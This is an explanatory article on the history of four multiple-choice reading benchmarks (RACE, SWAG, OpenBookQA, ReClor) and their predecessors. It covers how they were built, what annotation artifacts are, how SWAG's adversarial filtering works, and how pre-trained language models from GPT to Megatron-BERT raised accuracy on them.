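# RACE, SWAG, OpenBookQA and ReClor: what four early multiple-choice benchmarks tested and how language models overtook them

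## Why were machines given multiple-choice tests, and how do they answer them?

RACE, SWAG, OpenBookQA and ReClor are four collections of multiple-choice questions researchers released between 2017 and 2020 to measure how well computer programs understand written English. One easy RACE question asks how many hours a day a park is open, given the sentence "The park is open from 8 am to 5 pm." The choices are eight, nine, ten and eleven. A twelve-year-old learner of English can answer it, but a program cannot copy the answer from the sentence, because the word "nine" is not there.

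*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected reading questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) gave the start of a scene and asked which of four endings was most likely to come next. A month later, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that also require everyday knowledge, such as that a steel spoon is made of metal. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) took logic questions from the GMAT and the LSAT, the admission tests for business and law schools.

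### The tests that came before

Programs of this kind learn from examples, so researchers need thousands of solved questions to train them and a separate set to test them. Before 2017, no collection was both large and carefully made. *MCTest*, published by Richardson, Burges and Renshaw in 2013, has 660 short stories with four questions each. The stories are fictional and simple enough for a young child, so that a reader could usually find the answer only in the story itself. Richardson and colleagues chose multiple choice because it can test things like causal reasoning and still give a clear measure. But 2,640 questions are too few to train a neural network, and Lai and colleagues could not train theirs on MCTest. Also, a crude method called the "sliding window" scored 51.5%, about twice what blind guessing gives. It picks the option that, joined to the question, shares the most words with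 some stretch of the story.

*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) got round the shortage by generating questions automatically. Articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites carry bullet-point summaries. The researchers deleted one name from a bullet point and had the program restore it from the article, which gave them about a million questions. In "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson", for example, the missing name is Oisin Tymon. To keep programs from answering from general knowledge of the news, the researchers replaced every name with a code such as "ent193" and reshuffled the codes each time. They argued that, with this safeguard, performance on the questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

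Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) examined 100 of the CNN questions by hand in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. In 13 questions the words around the gap also appeared in the article, in 41 the question paraphrased a single sentence, and in 19 a partial overlap was enough to identify the answer. Only 2 required the reader to combine sentences, a large difference even for a small sample. The remaining 25 contained processing errors or were too ambiguous for a person to answer with confidence. A simple classifier, which relied mostly on matching neighbouring words and counting how often each name occurred, got 67.9% on CNN and beat every neural network in the paper that introduced the test. Chen and colleagues' own network reached 73.6%, close to the roughly 75% of questions that looked answerable, which left almost no room for improvement a year after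 the test's release.

SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) was both large and written by people, with 107,785 questions from crowd workers on 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the article, not a choice from a list. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", taken from a sentence about rain falling under gravity. Lai and colleagues objected that this design lets a program search for matching words and rules out whole types of question, such as which title best suits a passage or what attitude its author takes. They cited a hand-labelled sample of SQuAD in which 74% of questions fell into two categories, word matching and paraphrase of one sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues had found that only 13.6% of the examples they labelled needed reasoning across several sentences.

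Multiple-choice exam questions looked promising for testing machines because teachers had already written large numbers of them, the choices could use any words, and marking took no judgement.

### The format and its vocabulary

The *passage* is the text that a question refers to. OpenBookQA has no passages, only a separate list of science facts. The *options* are the answers offered for a question. All four tests offer four, one right and three wrong. A wrong option is called a *distractor*, and the list of right options is the *answer key*. *Accuracy* is the share of questions on which the program's choice matches the key. *Chance level* is the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 25% with four options. Mihaylov and colleagues also set a rule for ties in OpenBookQA. If a program ties *k* options, it earns 1/*k* of a point when the right one is among them, so a program that always ties all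 four scores exactly 25%.

Each benchmark has three sets of questions: a training set, from which the program learns; a development set, on which researchers compare versions and choose settings; and a test set, which they hold back for the final score.

| Test | Published by | Training | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Lai and colleagues | 87,866 | 4,887 | 4,934 | 97,687 |
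| SWAG | Zellers and colleagues | about 73,000 | about 20,000 | about 20,000 | about 113,000 |
| OpenBookQA | Mihaylov and colleagues | 4,957 | 500 | 500 | 5,957 |
| ReClor | Yu and colleagues | 4,638 | 500 | 1,000 | 6,138 |

Luck affects scores more on smaller test sets. Random guessing on OpenBookQA's 500 test questions would score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of attempts, while on RACE the same share of attempts would fall within about 1.2 points of 25%. A lead of a point or two on OpenBookQA therefore means little by itself.

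### From LSTM readers to prompted models

The first serious attempts at such questions used *LSTM readers*. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) takes in a text word by word, updating a fixed-size list of numbers. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this list could not hold enough information about a whole news article, so they added *attention*: the network gives every word of the passage a weight that depends on the question, and works from the weighted sum. On CNN this raised accuracy from 57.0% to 63.0%. Chen and colleagues refined the design, and Lai and colleagues ran the refined version on RACE. These readers learned nearly everything from the training questions of the test they were built to answer. Their only outside information was a table of word vectors, numbers that place words of similar meaning near each other.

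ELMo, released early in 2018, brought in much more. It is a *language model*, a network that learns to predict words from the words around them, so it can learn from any text without an answer key. Researchers fed ELMo's output as extra input into a reading model they had designed for the task.

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues dropped the separate reader. Their model, now known as GPT, is a Transformer, a type of network that relies on attention throughout. They trained it in two stages. In *pre-training*, it learned to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, which took a month on eight graphics processors, according to OpenAI. In *fine-tuning*, they trained the whole network further on the solved questions of a single task, and three passes through the training set were usually enough.

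In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues kept the two stages but changed the pre-training. GPT can use only the words to the left of the one it is predicting. For BERT, they picked 15% of the words at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source or came from somewhere else. They pre-trained BERT on 3.3 billion words, and fine-tuning it on a new task then took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. In the *HellaSwag* (2019) experiments, the best ELMo-based model needed all of SWAG's training questions to reach 59%, while BERT did better after 64 of them.

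OpenAI also found in 2018 that its model could choose options without fine-tuning, and that its accuracy rose as pre-training went on. The results were still poor, and on question answering they were worse than the sliding window's. Testing without fine-tuning became normal with far larger models, starting with GPT-3 in 2020. The researcher puts the question in a prompt, either after a handful of solved examples (*few-shot*) or with none (*zero-shot*), and uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers to determine its choice. There are several ways to do this, and they can give quite different scores.

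### How a fine-tuned model picks an option

Radford and colleagues described a procedure for multiple choice that Devlin and colleagues also used for SWAG, with small differences:

1. Join the passage, the question and one option into a single text, with a marker before the option.
2. Run the text through the network, which turns it into a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT).
3. Multiply each of those numbers by a weight that the network learned in fine-tuning, and add up the results. The sum is the option's score.
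4. Do the same for the other three options, separately.
5. Turn the four scores into probabilities and choose the option with the highest.

The last step uses a function called *softmax*. If the scores are *s*₁ to *s*₄, the probability of option *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃) + exp(*s*₄)).

Take the park question, with invented scores:

| Option | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
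|---|---|---|---|
| eight | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| nine | 2 | 7.39 | 64% |
| ten | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |
| eleven | −1 | 0.37 | 3% |

The exponentials add up to 11.48, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The model answers "nine", as it would without softmax, because the highest score always gets the highest probability. The probabilities matter in training, where the penalty for each question is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right option. Here the penalty is 0.44. If the right answer had been "eight", the penalty would have been 1.44, and training would have shifted the network's weights further to raise the score of "eight" relative to the others.

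The probabilities depend only on the differences between the four scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. The passage and question are identical in all four texts, so any fixed amount they added to each score would cancel. The passage can affect the choice only through how it combines with each option, and nothing in the procedure forces the network to learn that combination. If right options tend to look different from wrong ones, the network can also reduce the penalty by learning those differences.

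### Annotation artifacts

People who write many questions fall into habits. When Mihaylov and colleagues first collected OpenBookQA questions from crowd workers, option A was the right answer 69% of the time, presumably because the workers wrote the right answer before inventing the wrong ones. Shuffling the options fixes this, but habits of wording are harder to remove. They leave *annotation artifacts*, which are patterns in how people wrote the questions that give away the answer.

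The finding that made the term common came from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether a second sentence must be true given the first (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each type. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, giving it only the second sentence. Without the caption, the task should be close to impossible. The classifier got 67.0% right, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got between 52% and 54%, where the same guessing gets about 35%.

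The clues came from the workers' ordinary writing habits. To write a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or detail missing from the caption, which also made the sentence longer. For an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Some of this came from the instructions, which paired a sample caption about two dogs running through a field with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished data.

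Gururangan and colleagues then examined how this affected the scores of full models, which receive both sentences. They called the SNLI test items that their classifier got right "easy" and the others "hard". The strongest of the three models they retrained scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems right, though 72.7% is still well above guessing, so the model had probably learned something about how the two sentences relate. It may also have picked up clues that a word counter misses. Throwing out the easy items can create new clues, because if every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, "no" becomes a sign that the sentence is not a contradiction.

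A model of this type, which researchers train and test with part of each question missing, is a *partial-input baseline*. In a multiple-choice test the missing part is usually the passage, or both the passage and the question, leaving only the options. Researchers need to compare the model's score with chance level, to see how much the remaining text gives away, and with the full model's score, to see how much the missing part adds. The second comparison can mislead. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which presents a dataset that people wrote to fool models, a full model scored 43.3% on the second round of questions and a model given only the second sentence scored 42.6%. Neither score is far above the one-in-three chance level, so the narrow gap is a sign that the questions were very hard and gave little away. If both models had scored about 80%, the same gap would mean that the first sentence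 was hardly needed.

Test items written by a machine can also contain patterns that give away the answer. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a version of BERT trained on SNLI that saw only the second sentence of each item scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation items and 88% on items written by GPT-4.

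## What did RACE ask of a reader, and how did models catch up?

To build RACE, Lai and colleagues collected 519,878 exam questions on 137,918 passages from three free public websites in China. Cleaning removed more than four in five of the questions, leaving 97,687 on 27,933 passages.

Most of the cleaning rules were practical. The researchers removed duplicate passages and any question that did not have exactly four options. They also dropped questions that relied on a picture or table, since a program would receive only text, and questions containing the word "underlined" or "paragraph", because underlining and paragraph breaks were hard to reproduce. The last rule probably removed much of the exams' vocabulary testing, such as questions about the meaning of an underlined word in its sentence.

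One of the websites stored its answer keys as images. The researchers ran two optical character recognition programs, which convert images of text into text, and discarded every answer on which the programs disagreed. The task was easy because the keys contained only the letters A to D in a standard printed font. This check guards against misread letters, but not against mistakes in the original key.

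Lai and colleagues divided RACE into RACE-M, from middle-school exams for ages 12 to 15, and RACE-H, from high-school exams for ages 15 to 18. RACE-H passages average 353 words, against 231 in RACE-M. About 71% of the questions are in RACE-H, so a model's overall score is much closer to its RACE-H score than to its RACE-M score. The exams were for students learning English as a foreign language, so even the RACE-H passages use simpler English than a newspaper, and any difficulty has to come mostly from the questions.

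### The Penny Black

Lai and colleagues print one passage with all its questions. It is set in an English village about 150 years ago, when the receiver of a letter had to pay for it. Alice Brown looks at the envelope of a letter from her fiancé, Tom, and hands it back to the mailman, saying she cannot afford the postage. A gentleman feels sorry for her and pays. Alice then explains that she did not need the letter, which is empty, because Tom had agreed to put signs on the envelope. A cross means that he is well, and a circle means that he has found work. The gentleman, Sir Rowland Hill, proposes a cheap stamp for the sender to buy. The government accepts his plan, and the first stamp, the Penny Black, comes out in 1840.

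One question asks why the girl handed the letter back. Option B is that "she had no money to pay the postage", which is almost exactly what Alice tells the mailman. The answer key gives D, that she already knew what was in the letter. To choose it, a reader has to connect Alice's remark with her later explanation and see that the remark was an excuse. A program that counts shared words would probably go for B. (A pedant could object that Alice may have been short of money as well, and that an empty letter has no contents to know.)

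Another question asks about the first postage stamp, with the options "in England", "in America", "by Alice" and "in 1910". No sentence in the passage gives the place, so the reader has to infer it from the English village, Hill's plan and the government's consent, or eliminate the other options, one of which conflicts with the date in the text. Someone who knows the history of stamps could answer without reading the passage.

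### Five types of question

Lai and colleagues sorted a sample of questions into five types, listed in rising order of difficulty, to describe the whole collection. They borrowed the scheme from earlier work on CNN and other datasets, so they could compare their figures with SQuAD's.

| Type | What the reader must do | RACE-M | RACE-H | RACE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Find the stretch of passage that has the same words as the question | 29.4% | 11.3% | 15.8% | 39.8% |
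| Paraphrasing | Find the one sentence that has the same meaning in other words | 14.8% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 34.3% |
| Single-sentence reasoning | Infer the answer from one sentence | 31.3% | 34.1% | 33.4% | 8.6% |
| Multi-sentence reasoning | Combine information from several sentences | 22.6% | 26.9% | 25.8% | 11.9% |
| Ambiguous or insufficient | Nothing will do: the passage supports no answer, or more than one | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% |

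The RACE figures come from 100 passages, half from each level, with five questions each. Lai and colleagues posted them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and admitted only workers with the site's "master" status. Two workers answered each question and chose its type, which gave 1,000 labels for 500 questions. They earned $0.70 for a RACE-M passage and $1.00 for a RACE-H passage. The combined RACE column gives the high-school figures about three times the weight of the middle-school ones, roughly in line with the number of passages at each level.

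On these labels, 59.2% of RACE questions need reasoning, compared with 20.5% of SQuAD questions. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, since it is about four points either way on 500 questions, and somewhat more because the questions come in fives from the same passages. The reliability of the labels is a bigger worry. Lai and colleagues do not report how often the two workers agreed, and the workers got about 30% of the RACE-H questions wrong, so their judgments of what a right answer requires are doubtful. Different people labelled the SQuAD questions. Paraphrasing and single-sentence reasoning are also hard to tell apart, and if those two types are merged, they make up 52.6% of RACE questions and 42.9% of SQuAD questions, a difference of 9.7 points.

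The types at either end of the scale are easier to tell apart. RACE has less than half of SQuAD's share of word matching and more than twice its share of multi-sentence reasoning. So the claim that RACE demands more reasoning than SQuAD looks sound, but the exact figure of 59.2% deserves little weight.

Lai and colleagues also name five common subtypes of reasoning question, without giving their shares, and a question can belong to several:

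- *Detail reasoning* depends on a particular fact that simple matching will not find. The question about the first stamp is their example.
- *Whole-picture reasoning* depends on the entire story, as with Alice's letter.
- *Passage summarisation* asks for the main idea or the best title. One passage advises people on enjoying holiday meals without gaining weight, and the options for its title include "How to avoid weight gain over holidays" and "How to avoid holiday feasting". The passage is full of feasting, but it tells readers that they need not give up the foods they enjoy.
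- *Attitude analysis* asks what the author or a character thinks. In one example, "many people optimistically thought" that industry awards would lead to quieter appliances, and the question asks for the *author's* attitude to the awards. A reader who credits the author with other people's optimism will go wrong.
- *World knowledge* covers questions that need something from outside the text, usually simple arithmetic, like the one about the park's opening hours.

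Summarisation and attitude questions were the main novelty. Lai and colleagues knew of no earlier large dataset that had them.

### Scores at release

Lai and colleagues tried three programs. The sliding window, the word-overlap method from MCTest, needs almost no training. The Stanford Attentive Reader is the attention network that Chen and colleagues used on the CNN questions, adapted to compare its weighted sum of the passage with each option. The Gated-Attention Reader goes over the passage several times, each time adjusting its representation of every word based on the question. At the time, it was the best system on several other reading tests, with 77.9% on CNN.

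| | RACE-M | RACE-H | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.6% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Sliding window | 37.3% | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stanford Attentive Reader | 44.2% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 43.7% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Crowd workers | 85.1% | 69.4% | 73.3% |

The sliding window beat guessing by about 7 points on RACE, compared with about 27 on MCTest. The neural readers did better but still answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Lai and colleagues put the human ceiling at 94.5%, the share of questions they judged valid, and concluded that machines were still far below it.

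The researchers also broke the scores down by question type. Crowd workers did best on word matching, where the question's wording comes straight from the passage, and worst on reasoning. The sliding window also did better on word matching. The Stanford Attentive Reader did about as well on reasoning as on word matching, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that it had seen more reasoning questions in training, because RACE has more of them. They also pointed out that the options in an easy question can be hard for such a network to tell apart. If a question asks for a colour, for example, the word vectors for "green", "red", "blue" and "yellow" lie close together.

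Both explanations are plausible but untested. Only about 100 of the 500 labelled questions were word matching, so the accuracy on that type could be off by ten points in either direction, and a moderate advantage might not have shown. A model that got part of its score from the wording of the options alone would also do about equally well on every type. In any case, the network's 43% score did not mean that it had mastered the easy questions and failed on the hard ones.

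### Better readers, then pre-training

Researchers first responded to RACE by designing more elaborate networks. In *Dynamic Fusion Networks for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2017) built one that, for each question, picked one of three ways of comparing the passage, question and options, and decided how many times, up to five, to reread the passage. It correctly answered a question about how many parrots Robinson Crusoe mentions, where the text has a parrot called Poll and then "two more parrots". The network scored 51.5% on RACE-M and 45.7% on RACE-H, or 47.4% overall. In a comparison of combined models, removing both the choice of strategy and the repeated reading lowered accuracy only from 50.6% to 49.0%.

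GPT, from Radford and colleagues, had no parts designed for reading passages, yet it scored 62.9% on RACE-M, 57.4% on RACE-H and 59.0% overall, according to the comparison table in *XLNet* (2019). Its overall score was 11.6 points above that of the best single model of the year before. BERT-large, the larger version of BERT, reached 72.0%, close to the crowd workers' 73.3%. De Wynter and Perry note in *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (2020) that Pan and colleagues obtained the BERT-large score with their own training procedure.

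Researchers still built specialised readers, now on top of a pre-trained model, but these improved scores only a little. An ensemble (several trained models that answer together) that added a matching component to BERT scored 74.1%, 2.1 points more than BERT alone.

The middle-school questions (RACE-M) also became easier for machines than the high-school ones (RACE-H), as they were for people. The Gated-Attention Reader had scored slightly lower on RACE-M than on RACE-H, but GPT scored 5.5 points higher on RACE-M and BERT 6.5 points higher. This gap does not show that the new models understood the passages, because the sliding window, which only counts shared words, also scored 6.9 points higher on RACE-M.

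### More text and longer training

Over about three months in the summer of 2019, the record accuracy on RACE rose from 72% to the high eighties. The models were close relatives of BERT, and the papers include enough controlled comparisons to show roughly where the gains came from.

XLNet changed the pre-training task. To restore the missing words "New York" in "New York is a city", BERT predicts each word from "is a city" without using the other. XLNet predicts words one after another in a random order, so it can use "New" when it predicts "York". It also has a mechanism for carrying information over from earlier stretches of a long text, and removing that mechanism from a smaller version of the model lowered its RACE score by about a point. When trained on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, with the same settings, XLNet scored 77.4% on RACE, while the best of three versions of BERT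 scored 75.1%. With roughly ten times as much text, XLNet reached 81.7%.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, questioned how much of this was due to the new design. They kept BERT's network and its basic exercise of restoring hidden words, and changed the training. They used 160 gigabytes of text where BERT had used 16, trained for longer, processed more text at each step, chose new words to hide each time a passage came round, and dropped BERT's second exercise, the one on whether two sentences belonged together. Their model, RoBERTa, scored 83.2%, higher than XLNet. (Their own table gives 81.3% for RACE-H. Later papers print 81.8%, and only that figure fits the overall score.)

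The XLNet team then retrained their model with RoBERTa's settings and got 85.4%. With equal training, XLNet led BERT's design by 2.3 points on the small collection of text and 2.2 points on the large one. More text and a better training recipe added about 8 points to each design. The comparison is imperfect because RoBERTa differs from the original BERT in several small ways, but it suggests that network design mattered much less than how long the model trained and on how much text.

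Other experiments changed one factor at a time. In *MPNet* (2020), a model the size of the smaller BERT went from 70.4% to 76.1% when its pre-training text grew from 16 to 160 gigabytes. RACE-H improved by 6.8 points and RACE-M by only 2.9, so the extra text helped more on the harder exams. *ALBERT* (2019) found a smaller gain of 2 points from extra text, but its model had only 12 million parameters (the adjustable weights of a network) and may have been too small to take full advantage. *ALBERT* also showed that longer training on the same text raised BERT-large's score on the development set from 73.9% after 125,000 steps to 77.3% after 400,000.

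### Size

ALBERT aimed to make models larger without running out of computer memory. A Transformer is a stack of layers, and in BERT each layer has its own weights. Lan and colleagues used one set of weights for all the layers, which saved enough parameters to make each layer far wider, with 4,096 numbers for every word compared with 1,024 in BERT-large. They trained four sizes of ALBERT for the same number of steps on BERT's original text, and development-set accuracy on RACE rose with size: 64.0%, 68.5%, 74.8% and 82.3%.

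The largest ALBERT has 235 million parameters, fewer than BERT-large's 334 million, but it takes about three times as long to process the same text, so it saves memory but not computation. The XLNet team left ALBERT out of its comparisons because this difference made them awkward. Lan and colleagues also trained BERT-large for as many hours as ALBERT, and ALBERT still scored higher on RACE, 82.5% to 77.3%.

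ALBERT also replaced the exercise that RoBERTa had dropped, which a model can often do by noticing a change of topic. In the new exercise, the model had to tell whether two neighbouring pieces of text were in the right order, which takes some grasp of how one leads to the other. The change raised the smallest model's RACE accuracy from 62.3% to 64.0%. With all the changes, more training text and 1.5 million training steps, a single ALBERT model reached 86.5% on the test set.

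*Megatron-LM* (2019) gives the clearest evidence on model size. Earlier attempts to enlarge BERT had made it worse, but *Megatron-LM* showed that reordering some operations inside each layer could prevent this. Of three BERT-style models trained by the same method, the one with 336 million parameters scored 83.0% on RACE, the one with 1.3 billion scored 87.3%, and the one with 3.9 billion scored 89.5%. The largest trained for fewer steps than the others, so the comparison may understate its advantage. All three were fine-tuned on RACE's training questions. GPT-3, which was far larger but not fine-tuned on them, scored lower.

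| Single model | Date | RACE-M | RACE-H | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 62.9% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| BERT-large | 2019 | 76.6% | 70.1% | 72.0% |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 85.4% | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 86.5% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| ALBERT | September 2019 | 89.0% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| XLNet, retrained | late 2019 | 88.6% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| Megatron-BERT, 3.9 billion parameters | 2019–20 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 89.5% |

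A much smaller model could nearly match RoBERTa on RACE. De Wynter and Perry built Bort, a network with four layers and 56 million parameters, about a sixth of RoBERTa's size, and trained it to imitate RoBERTa's outputs. Bort scored 85.9% on RACE-M and 80.7% on RACE-H, within about a point of RoBERTa on each, and ran roughly 20 times as fast on a CPU. The method still required the large model, because RoBERTa guided both Bort's pre-training and its fine-tuning.

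### Combining models

The highest scores all come from ensembles, which average the probabilities that several models give each option and choose the option with the highest average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gives the right option 40% and a distractor 45%, while two others give the right option 60% and 55%. The right option averages about 52%, so the ensemble answers correctly even though the first model alone would have chosen the distractor. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes.

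| System | Single model | Ensemble | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Fusion Network, nine copies | 47.4% | 51.2% | 3.8 |
| ALBERT, several versions | 86.5% | 89.4% | 2.9 |
| Megatron-BERT, five copies | 89.5% | 90.9% | 1.4 |
| Single-choice model (2020) | 90.7% | 91.4% | 0.7 |

Lan and colleagues combined 12- and 24-layer ALBERT models from different points in pre-training and got 91.2% on RACE-M and 88.6% on RACE-H. The Megatron-BERT ensemble reached 93.1% and 90.0%. At that level, an ensemble has few mistakes left to correct, and some of those will be on questions with a wrong answer in the key, which averaging predictions can't fix.

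The last row comes from *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with Single-choice Decision and Transfer Learning* (2020). Its model judges whether each option is correct separately, much as de Wynter and Perry had Bort do, instead of comparing all four. Because this method doesn't need exactly four options, the researchers could add training questions from question-answering datasets with other formats. Their single model scored 90.7%, nearly matching the Megatron-BERT ensemble.

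Differences this small do not mean much. With 4,934 test questions and an accuracy near 90%, chance alone can move a score by about 0.8 points in either direction. ALBERT's ensemble at 89.4% and the largest Megatron-BERT at 89.5% are practically tied, and the half point between the two best ensembles could be luck. The 47-point gain in the roughly three years after RACE's release is too large to be chance, and it brought models to within about 3 points of the ceiling that Lai and colleagues had estimated.

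## How was SWAG built to block shortcuts?

Teachers wrote the wrong options in RACE, and Lai and colleagues used them unchanged. SWAG's (Situations With Adversarial Generations) builders put most of their effort into the wrong options. Gururangan and colleagues had just shown how much a classifier could gain from crowd workers' writing habits, so Zellers and colleagues had a language model write the wrong options and used other programs to remove those that were easy to recognise.

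### The task

A SWAG question consists of a complete sentence, the opening noun phrase of a second sentence, and four possible endings for it. In one example, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano, and the second sentence begins with "She". The wrong endings are that she "smiles with someone as the music plays", is in the crowd watching dancers, or sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". Music, a bench and a crowd all fit the topic, so topic alone does not identify the right ending. A reader has to know that people who sit down at a piano on a stage are usually about to play it.

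Zellers and colleagues call this *grounded commonsense inference*. It is grounded because the sentences describe physical scenes from videos, although the model receives only the captions. It is commonsense because the answer depends on everyday knowledge of what objects are for and what people do with them.

SWAG tests whether a model can pick the most likely ending, whereas in entailment the second sentence must be true if the first one is. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, from which it follows that there are at least three people on the dock. The pianist, however, might not touch the keys, since she could stand up and leave.

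To test whether entailment skill would carry over to SWAG, Zellers and colleagues trained ESIM, a network that compares two sentences word by word, on SNLI. ESIM then rated each SWAG ending as entailed, neutral or contradictory, and a small model chose an ending from those ratings. This method got 36.1%, while ESIM trained on SWAG itself got 59.2%. The researchers concluded that the two datasets require different kinds of reasoning. The gap probably overstates that difference, because training on SWAG also lets a network learn how SWAG's right and wrong endings are written. The SWAG-trained ESIM still got 45.7% without the first sentence.

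### From captions to questions

The correct endings come from two collections of captions. ActivityNet Captions describes 20,000 YouTube clips of 203 activities, such as gymnastics and playing the guitar. The Large Scale Movie Description Challenge has 128,000 captions from film scripts and audio descriptions. Its captions replace characters' names with "someone", which is why so many SWAG sentences are about "someone".

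Each question is made from two consecutive captions. The first is the context, and a parser (a program that analyses grammar) splits the second into its noun phrase and the rest, which becomes the correct ending. Neighbouring captions in a film can describe events far apart in time, so the researchers dropped pairs more than 25 seconds apart. They also dropped sentences that were very short or had rare words. The dataset has 113,557 questions, 62,118 from films and 51,439 from YouTube clips.

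To generate the wrong endings, Zellers and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next word, first on books and then on the captions. They divided the captions into five parts and trained five copies of the model, so that each copy generated endings only for captions it had not trained on. Otherwise a copy might have reproduced the real ending.

The model wrote 1,023 different endings for each context. The researchers avoided beam search, a common way of finding a highly probable sentence, because its output is unusually predictable and a classifier could recognise it from that alone. The endings tended to be on topic but made little physical sense. For example, after a sentence in which a mixer creams butter, one ending had the sugar "using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley".

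### Adversarial filtering

A language model has writing habits too, and a classifier can learn them. Zellers and colleagues generated far more endings than they needed so that they could keep the ones hardest to tell from real captions. Their method, *adversarial filtering*, starts with nine generated endings for each context and repeats these steps:

1. Split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% held out.
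2. Train a classifier on the training part to score real endings above generated ones.
3. In each held-out context, find the generated endings that score below the real one. These are the easy endings.
4. Replace two of them with unused endings, from the same context's 1,023, that the classifier scores higher.
5. Start again with a new random split and retrain the classifier.

The loop stops when the classifier's accuracy levels off.

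Here is one round for the mixer context, with invented scores and only two generated endings instead of nine. The second sentence begins with "Sugar".

| Ending | Status before the round | Score |
|---|---|---|
| is added to the mixing bowl | real | 1.2 |
| is putting vegetable fruits | in use | −1.5 |
| is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley | in use | −0.4 |
| is placed in the oven | unused | 1.6 |
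| is put on top of the vegetables | unused | 0.7 |

Both endings in use score below 1.2, so they are easy, and the algorithm swaps them for the two unused ones. The oven ending scores above the real one, so the classifier now gets this question wrong. The vegetable ending scores below the real one, but the algorithm accepts it because the published rule requires only a higher score than the ending it replaces. A later round may remove it. A person would still pick the mixing bowl, since neither replacement is a sensible thing to do with sugar at that point in a recipe.

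The repeated random splits matter because swapping endings can create new patterns. If many of the new endings mentioned ovens, "oven" would become a sign of a wrong answer. The next classifier trains on the changed endings, so it can learn that sign, and the next swaps then counteract it. Zellers and colleagues ran roughly 140 rounds, and each context was held out in about one in five, or some 28 times.

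### The aim in symbols

Zellers and colleagues also state formally what the loop is meant to achieve. Let *D* be a dataset of *N* items, each an input *x*ᵢ with its label *y*ᵢ. Let *f* be a type of classifier with adjustable weights *θ*, and let *L* be its loss, a number that is larger when its answers are worse. For each item *i*, find the weights that work best on all the other items:

*θ*ᵢ\* = the *θ* that minimises *L*(*f* with weights *θ*, *D* without item *i*)

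Then measure the loss on the item left out, and average over all items:

*I*(*D*, *f*) = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ *L*(*f* with weights *θ*ᵢ\*, item *i*)

A dataset is *adversarial* for a type of classifier *f* if the error *I* is high, meaning that such a classifier does badly on a new item even after training on every other item in the dataset. This standard is stricter than testing a model on unfamiliar material, because the training and test items come from the same source.

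Maximising *I* directly is impractical because there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine endings from 1,023 for a single context, and each choice affects what the classifier learns about all the others. The loop is a workable approximation that uses random 80/20 splits instead of leaving out one item at a time.

The definition always refers to a particular *f*. A dataset can be adversarial for a simple classifier and easy for a better one, so the choice of classifiers for the filtering matters a lot.

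### Four classifiers for style

Zellers and colleagues chose four small networks that respond to style:

- The first works from the lengths of the context and the ending and from *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It also uses the probability of the last word, because generated sentences sometimes hit the limit of 25 words or punctuation marks and break off unnaturally.
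- The second averages the word vectors of the second sentence, ignoring word order.
- The third looks for telling runs of two to five words in the second sentence.
- The fourth reads the second sentence with everything except the 100 commonest words replaced by parts of speech, such as "noun" or "verb". This leaves mostly grammar.

A further small network combines the four into one classifier, and the researchers trained all the parts together in each round.

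At the start, the classifier picked out the real ending about 60% of the time. By the end, its accuracy was close to chance, which should be 10% with one real ending against nine generated ones. To save time, the researchers used only the perplexity network for the first 100 rounds. That network got worse at telling real endings from generated ones, but the combined classifier still did well. Its accuracy dropped substantially only after the researchers added the other three models to the filtering.

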